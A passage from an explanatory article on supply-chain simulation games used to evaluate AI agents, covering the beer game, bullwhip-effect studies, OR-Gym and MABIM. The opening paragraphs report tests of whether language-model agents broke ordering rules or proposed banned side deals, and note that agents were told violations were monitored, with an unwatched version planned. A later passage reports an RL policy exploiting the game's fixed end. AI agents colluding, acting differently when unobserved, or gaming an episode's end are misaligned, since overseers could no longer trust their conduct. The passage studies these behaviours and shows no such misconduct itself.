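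The game also tests whether agents follow rules under pressure. A company can't order more than one truckload of 60 units, spend cash it doesn't have, or exceed its production capacity. Excluding failed replies, the simulator blocked only 9 of the three models' 864 orders, nearly all because the company couldn't pay. A blocked order is poor evidence of an intention to cheat, since the scripted base-stock rule had seven orders blocked per game when there was a fire, because it doesn't account for these limits.

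The agents could post public messages, but the rules banned payments, kickbacks and agreements that hurt customers. Most messages shared orders, stock figures or forecasts, which the rules allowed. A keyword search found no proposals for side deals involving money. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the game gave the agents no way to transfer money and the prompt said that the organisers recorded violations. The paper describes plans to add money transfers and a version in which agents aren't told that anyone is watching.

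### Do real supply chains amplify orders?

Many real supply chains amplify swings in demand, but usually less dramatically than the beer game suggests. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of goods flowing into US industries with the variance of their sales. Wholesale industries amplified demand swings, but most retail and manufacturing industries didn't. Industries with strongly seasonal sales tended to smooth demand.

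Seasonality matters because firms can predict it. A toy factory, for example, can produce steadily all year to meet a December peak. Demand in the classic beer game has no seasons, so players have no opportunity to smooth production this way.

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, replied with data on 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008. They note that 39 of the 75 industries in the earlier study amplified demand, but 61 did once the seasonal pattern was removed. In their own data, about two thirds of the companies amplified demand even with the seasonal pattern left in.

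The two studies are compatible because swings in individual firms' orders can cancel out in industry totals. Suppose two firms each sell 10 units a month. One orders 20 in odd months and none in even months, and the other does the reverse. Each firm's orders vary more than its sales, but together they order 20 units every month. Cachon and colleagues had acknowledged that individual firms might show the effect even where their industry doesn't.

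The variance of orders was 15.8 per cent higher than the variance of demand at the average company, and 6.7 per cent higher at the median company. Among Croson and Donohue's students, variance increased by about 75 per cent per stage. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because the company data are quarterly and combine many products, which hides weekly swings in a single product. Even so, a third of the companies didn't amplify demand, and the average amplification was a third smaller after 1994 than before.

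Amplification can also occur without panic. Bray and Mendelson attribute 30 per cent of it to changes in demand that companies knew about more than nine months in advance. They also show that amplifying demand can be the best policy when running short or overstocking costs much more than changing production.

The beer game takes this to the extreme because changing production costs nothing, so an agent can score well with orders that would be ruinous for a real factory. The omission is strange for a game that began with General Electric's puzzle about swings in production. Charging for each change in production would make the score more relevant to a real factory, though the usual fixed targets might no longer be best.

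### Richer simulations and what they give up

*OR-Gym* (Hubbs, Perez and colleagues, 2020) includes a four-stage supply chain with limited production capacity, in one version with backlogs and another with lost sales. One program places all the orders, so the game tests planning rather than coordination. The table gives average profits over 30 days for the backlog version.

| Method | Profit |
|---|---|
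| Perfect foresight | 547 |
| Planning again each day for average demand | 508 |
| Learned policy (PPO) | 439 |
| Best fixed targets found | 388 |

The learned policy beat fixed targets by 13 per cent, but part of that lead comes from fitting its orders to the end of the game. Customers want about 600 units in total, 400 are already in stock on the first day, and anything left at the end is worthless. The learned policy ran its stock down towards day 30, while the fixed-target policy kept ordering. Hubbs and colleagues point out that running down stock would harm a business that continued after day 30, and suggest training without a fixed end.

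*A Versatile Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Inventory Management* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces MABIM, a simulator built from real retail data. It adds many products, with up to 2,000 competing for space in each warehouse, in chains of up to three warehouses. Sales are lost when a product is out of stock. Each product in each warehouse has its own agent.

These additions expose weaknesses that the beer game can't. With one warehouse and 200 products, independent PPO agents earned 9,830, compared with 8,810 for a reorder rule tuned on the test data. With 2,000 products, they earned only 1,960, while the rule earned 7,970.

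The PPO agents also performed poorly in longer chains. With three warehouses, they earned 4,250, about half as much as base-stock rules. A mixed chain, with PPO agents upstream and base-stock rules elsewhere, earned 10,140. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of information passing between warehouses. The reward may matter more, because each agent learned only from its own product's profit in its own warehouse, and Mousa and colleagues' agents performed worse with a similar reward.

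This realism makes the best possible score unknown. Even a rule tuned on the test data doesn't set an upper limit, since the PPO agents beat it with 200 products. Neither simulator comes with results from human players, so we can't tell from a score whether an agent would do better than the people it might replace. *MANGO Arena* may provide some of the missing human results, since student teams are due to play it with the same rules and disruptions as the language models.
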